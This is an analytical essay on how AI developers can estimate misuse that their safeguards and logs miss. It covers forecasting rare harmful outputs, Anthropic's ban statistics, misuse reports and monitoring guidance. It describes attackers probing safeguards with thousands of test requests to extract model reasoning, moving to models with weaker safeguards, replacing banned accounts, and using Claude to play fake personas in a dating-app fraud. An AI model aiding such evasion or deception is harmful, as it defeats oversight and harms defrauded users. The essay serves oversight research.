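The chance that an attempt succeeds is easier to study without logs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast harmful answers too rare to appear in an ordinary test. A model that refuses a request once may answer it on the thousandth try, because its output is partly random. They measured the probability of a harmful answer to each test query, then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

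The prediction relies on a regular pattern in these highest probabilities. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, it will be about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 would then have about a one-in-60 chance of producing a harmful answer, although a test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced none.

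Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the query counts they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time, and the method underestimated the danger in about a third of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries, underestimated the danger in 72% of cases.

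Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because calculating it takes little compute. In a smaller test of whether the model gave useful instructions in any wording, the method was right three times out of four when predicting whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as users' future queries. In these experiments, another AI model wrote the queries and, unlike a determined person, did not adapt them after a refusal. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two distributions differ. They suggest building test sets from past usage, but if skilled misuse attempts are missing from the logs, a test set built from those logs will contain mostly crude ones, and the forecast will be too low.

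The developer also needs to know how many attempts the forecast should cover, and can't learn this from a better estimate of the chance of success per attempt. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 21% with 240 attempts and 91% with 2,400.

### Reports from outside the company

Developers get some information about misuse only from other people. CP24 (2026) reports that a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed eight people and then herself on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account of hers in June 2025, after an automated system and human reviewers found a policy violation. OpenAI already had a system for detecting banned users who return, but O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company discovered her second account only after her name became public.

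The case shows that a developer can use a name from the police to link accounts that its own systems have failed to link. It is not evidence that OpenAI missed further misuse, because the letter doesn't say what she used the second account for.

Police can also search a suspect's computer and find conversations that a developer has deleted, or that took place on several companies' models. But they investigate only some crimes, and often months later. Victims can report harm from a session that reviewers thought was innocent. For example, someone who lost money to fraud may still have the messages the model wrote. But the victim may not know that an AI wrote them, let alone which one, and a failed attempt may have no victim to report it.

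Bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting ways around the safeguards, can reveal a method that leaves no recognisable trace in the logs. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer also buy such methods on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. A bounty report shows that a method works but not how many people have used it. The developer can look for earlier uses in whatever sessions it still has.

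Other AI companies can see what happens when a user gives up on one model and tries another. If two companies compared records of banned users, they could estimate how much misuse had moved between them. The comparison would still miss users who had moved to a model on their own computer, and the companies would have to protect the privacy of people they had banned by mistake.

Outside reports can also serve as the second source in capture–recapture. Suppose the developer has logged 240 attempts, and police and victims report 40 cases that it can trace to its model, 10 of which were already in the logs. The estimated total is 240 × 40 ÷ 10, or 960. But if the police knew about 5 of those 10 only because the developer had told them, those 5 are not independent of the logs. Excluding them leaves 35 reports, 5 of which are in the logs, and raises the estimate to 1,680, with an interval of roughly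 800 to 3,800.

Outside reports mostly concern successful attempts, which the logs may record less often than failed ones, so 1,680 could be too high an estimate for all attempts. The developer would do better to apply the fraction 5 in 35 only to successful attempts. If the logs contain 17 of these, there were about 119 in total.

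## What published enforcement figures show

Outsiders can't run most of these checks, so they depend on the figures that developers publish. Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and fewer for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). It then reported 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and almost eight times that number for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

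| Half-year | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic gave no reason for the jump. It also did not publish the number of bans for each kind of violation or the total number of accounts, so readers can't turn the count into a rate. At least six things could have contributed, and each would need a different figure to test it:

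| Possible cause | Figure that would test it |
|---|---|
| More people misused Claude | Share of sessions with misuse in a random sample, using the same definition each time |
| Anthropic caught more of them | Share of planted violations that it detected in each half-year |
| It banned accounts for more reasons | Bans by reason |
| Banned users opened more new accounts | Bans of accounts linked to an earlier ban |
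| Claude had more users | Active and new accounts in each half-year |
| More of the bans were mistakes | Share of mistakes in a random sample of bans |

Several modest changes can combine to produce a large rise in bans. Suppose the number of users doubles, each person who breaks the rules opens two accounts instead of one, and the developer catches 80% of these accounts instead of 40%. Bans then rise eightfold, although the share of people who break the rules has not changed.

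Anthropic did expand its list of reasons for banning accounts, but it did so before the largest jump. In August 2025 it said it banned accounts for breaking its usage policy. By January 2026 it had added violations of its terms of service and its supported regions policy, and it used the same wording in July 2026. It may still have enforced these rules more strictly in 2026. It had begun identity checks by April, and it says it bans accounts that fail them. Business Today adds that people under 18 can lose their accounts. A ban for age or location is not evidence that the person asked for anything harmful.

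There is direct evidence that banned accounts are replaced. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Those bans would have added nearly 5,000 to the total while hardly reducing misuse. One account can also carry requests from many people. Over ten days, the Chinese AI company Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts. But campaigns like these account for little of the jump. Anthropic has published the size of pools for Alibaba, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies, and they total about 12,000 accounts, or 0.1% of 11.4 million.

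About 3.5% of the users Anthropic banned appealed in each of the last two half-years, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or become more willing to reverse bans.

The worst-case method gives a range for the share of bans that were mistakes. If every appeal concerned a ban from the same half-year and Anthropic decided them all correctly, at least 42,000 bans, or 0.4%, were mistakes. Nobody appealed about 11 million of the bans, and if those were all mistakes too, the share would be 97%. The 11% success rate of appeals is a poor guide to the unappealed bans, because someone who runs thousands of throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal. A careful review of 1,000 randomly chosen bans would narrow the range far more than another million appeals would.

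Anthropic gives more detail about child sexual abuse material. It sent 5,005 pieces of content to the US clearing house for this material in the second half of 2025, and 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Of those reports, 12,614 came from matching uploads to a list of known images and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones, so the classifier can't explain most of the increase. This comparison is uncertain, though, because Anthropic switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports, and one report may cover several pieces.

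The ban total for the second half of 2026 will be hard to compare with earlier totals because Anthropic expanded its detection systems in August and September and changed its usage policy on 12 November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). The new policy forbids networks of fake websites built to influence search engines and AI answers, but no longer forbids all personalised targeting of voters. Some accounts would therefore break the rules under one policy but not the other.

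### The September 2026 misuse report

The operations described in Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only one involving Fable or the more restricted Mythos-class models was a case of illicit distillation (copying a model through its answers). At least four explanations fit this finding, and more than one may be true, so it does not establish that the safeguards on Fable 5 stopped nearly all misuse.

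The safeguards stopped or diverted some misuse. Investigators saw the Chinese company Zhipu try to extract Fable's cybersecurity abilities and eventually give up because the safeguards had spoiled its results. Zhipu's staff then moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged that both had weaker safeguards. This displacement lowered *a*, the share of would-be attempts still made, for Fable, while attempts on the two other models rose. Anthropic could probably see part of the move only because Zhipu used Opus 4.6 to grade the other company's answers. We can't tell from one case how often this happens.

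Fallback could also have kept Fable 5 out of the report. If Anthropic lists a case under the model that answered, an operation that began on Fable 5 would appear as misuse of Opus.

The report covers 274 days, from December 2025 to August 2026, but the public could use Fable 5 on only about 65 of them. If a report described 20 cases spread evenly over that period, about five would fall within those 65 days. If each of those five had a 10% chance of involving Fable 5, there would still be a 59% chance that none did. Investigations also take time, so Anthropic may not have finished looking into operations that began in July or August. Few people had the chance to misuse the Mythos models.

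Finally, Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Anthropic's web page *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources as the ways its investigators find cases. An operation that escapes all of these does not enter the report. The September report describes one that could easily have done so, a network of fake dating apps. Its operators used Claude to play invented people, who sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments. Someone labelling those conversations one at a time would have marked almost all of them harmless, so *c*, the recording fraction, would have been close to zero until investigators discovered the whole operation.

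Attackers also change their methods as they learn what works. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic's systems rejected the vast majority, and the attacker then built a larger attack from the techniques that had succeeded. The success rate in the test would have been a very poor forecast of the success rate in the larger attack.

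Anthropic says the cases are its most notable and novel, not typical misuse, so Fable 5 may still appear in cases it did not publish. Anthropic could test the four explanations by publishing how much people used Fable 5, how much confirmed misuse began there regardless of which model answered, and the share of planted misuse attempts on Fable 5 that its systems recognised.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

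Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what each account did to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The most common specific activity was developing malware, which 560 accounts (67%) had done.

Two-thirds of the accounts in the study wrote malware, but the share among all people who misuse Claude for hacking could be lower or higher. An account entered the study only if Anthropic had detected it, banned it and recorded enough detail to identify its techniques. If malware developers made up 40% of attackers and were three times as likely as the others to meet these conditions, they would make up 67% of the study. The result would be the same if they made up 80% of attackers but were half as likely to meet the conditions, because careful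 developers hide their work.

Safeguards may also have affected which techniques appeared. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used Claude for lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models more to prepare an attack than to carry it out. That may be right, but the number would also be low if refusals and bans ended many projects before they reached the later stages.

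The accounts also seemed to become more dangerous. The share with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. It could explain the whole rise if it made riskier accounts about two and a half times as likely to enter the study, relative to low-risk ones, as before. The risk scores also draw partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so an improved classifier could change both which accounts the study included and how risky they looked.

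There is some evidence of a real change. Accounts in the second half more often used Claude for tasks that usually come after a break-in, such as finding out which user accounts exist on a network. This pattern could also have appeared because detection got better at catching people who had already broken in. The 832 accounts were chosen for their detail, so they can't by themselves establish Guru and colleagues' conclusion that the number of attackers using AI is growing.

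Anthropic has since used the findings to update its classifiers, so that they catch more of the techniques common among high-risk accounts. A repeat of the study will probably include more of these accounts even if attackers' behavior has not changed.

### Figures that do have a denominator

In October 2026 Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, included an estimate that comes closer to a rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. In *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes*, van Ess (2026) applies these percentages to the first half's revenue of $16.3 billion and gets at least $814 million to $1.14 billion.

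This is a share of money, which can differ greatly from a share of users or sessions. A company that copies Claude through thousands of accounts pays far more than someone who asks for one phishing email. The estimate also includes customers who broke commercial terms, which need not be dangerous.

The true share could be higher than 5% to 7%, because that range covers revenue that customers brought in before Anthropic restricted or ended their access and leaves out customers it has never caught. If the customers it caught brought in three-quarters of all revenue from rule-breaking, the true share would be about 7% to 9%. Anthropic warns that the estimate may change as it finds activity it had missed, and that some users may return through replacement accounts.

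Anthropic expects the share to fall now that it has expanded its detection systems. Better detection can raise the share by uncovering customers who would otherwise have gone unnoticed, or lower it by ending their access sooner. A lower share next year could mean less misuse, faster bans or more skilful evasion.

None of the other rates mentioned earlier measures the remaining misuse of an AI model. Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions is the share that were flagged, OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations counts misbehaviour by the models themselves, and Pinterest's daily estimate covers an image-sharing site.

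OpenAI and Google also publish accounts of misuse they have found. Anthropic's September report mentions a Google threat tracker on attempts to copy models, and warnings OpenAI has issued on the same subject since early 2025. Such accounts can help other companies recognise an attack, but like Anthropic's cases, they come from investigations. No large AI developer is known to publish an estimate, based on a random sample, of the share of its sessions that contain misuse.

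### Monitoring guidance and reporting rules

NIST's March 2026 report on monitoring helps explain why such figures are scarce. Rao and colleagues held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They collected the participants' opinions and the papers' findings about what makes monitoring difficult, but did not measure how common each problem is.

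Automated judgements are hard to check after deployment because the correct labels, or ground truth, often arrive late, cost a lot or don't exist. Many systems also spread their logs across separate machines and services, which makes it hard to assemble a complete record. Even a complete record of use may not show what a person intended.

People at the workshops also raised the streetlight effect and Goodhart's law. The streetlight effect is the habit of looking where data are easy to find, as when an analyst studies only stored and flagged sessions. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people are under pressure to improve it. For example, if a company rewarded staff for banning more accounts, they could raise the number by banning the ones that are easiest to find.

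Companies have few incentives to share what they learn. Participants said incident reports depend heavily on news coverage and much of the relevant information is proprietary. Rao and colleagues also cite earlier research that found little information about how developers respond when users break their rules, or whether they offer appeals. Anthropic publishes more about bans and appeals than that research would lead us to expect. One participant called recording uncertainty in monitoring "extremely important and underappreciated", but Anthropic publishes its ban totals without any estimate of what it missed.

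NIST's report is not binding, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires many online services to report on how they moderate content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* covers only certain features of Claude.ai. It describes automated detection, user reports, the blocking of web addresses and action against accounts, all of which concern detected violations.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to track serious incidents and report them to the authorities. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. A list of serious incidents leaves out failed attempts and smaller harms, and neither law requires a developer to estimate how much misuse its safeguards have kept out of its records.

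### What outsiders would need to calculate bounds

No developer is known to have published an estimate of how far its own safeguards distort its misuse figures. Anthropic's warnings about undetected customers and replacement accounts acknowledge part of the problem without putting a number on it. A developer could let outsiders calculate useful bounds by publishing five things:

1. The number of sessions in the period, with a description of any traffic that the count leaves out.
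2. The number of attempts and successes that reviewers found in a random sample of sessions, with the size of the sample and the chances of selection.
3. The share of planted attempts that it logged as misuse, separately for successes and failures.
4. The number of requests that a filter rejected before the model could answer and that nobody can now review.
5. A lower limit on *a*, for example from a trial of delayed bans.

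A developer publishing enforcement figures would need to use the same definition of misuse from one period to the next, or publish figures under both definitions when it changed. Exact detection rates for each kind of misuse could help attackers find the weakest check, so the developer might publish rounded ranges and give the details to an outside auditor.

Suppose that a developer estimates 240 logged attempts and 17 logged successes per million sessions. In tests, it logs 40% to 60% of all planted attempts but only 25% to 50% of the successful ones. If real attempts are about as easy to recognise as planted ones, users made between 400 and 600 attempts per million sessions, and between 34 and 68 of them succeeded. If a trial also shows that users still make at least half of their would-be attempts, there were at most 1,200 would-be attempts per million sessions. Sampling error would widen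 each range somewhat, by an amount that an outsider could calculate from the sample sizes.
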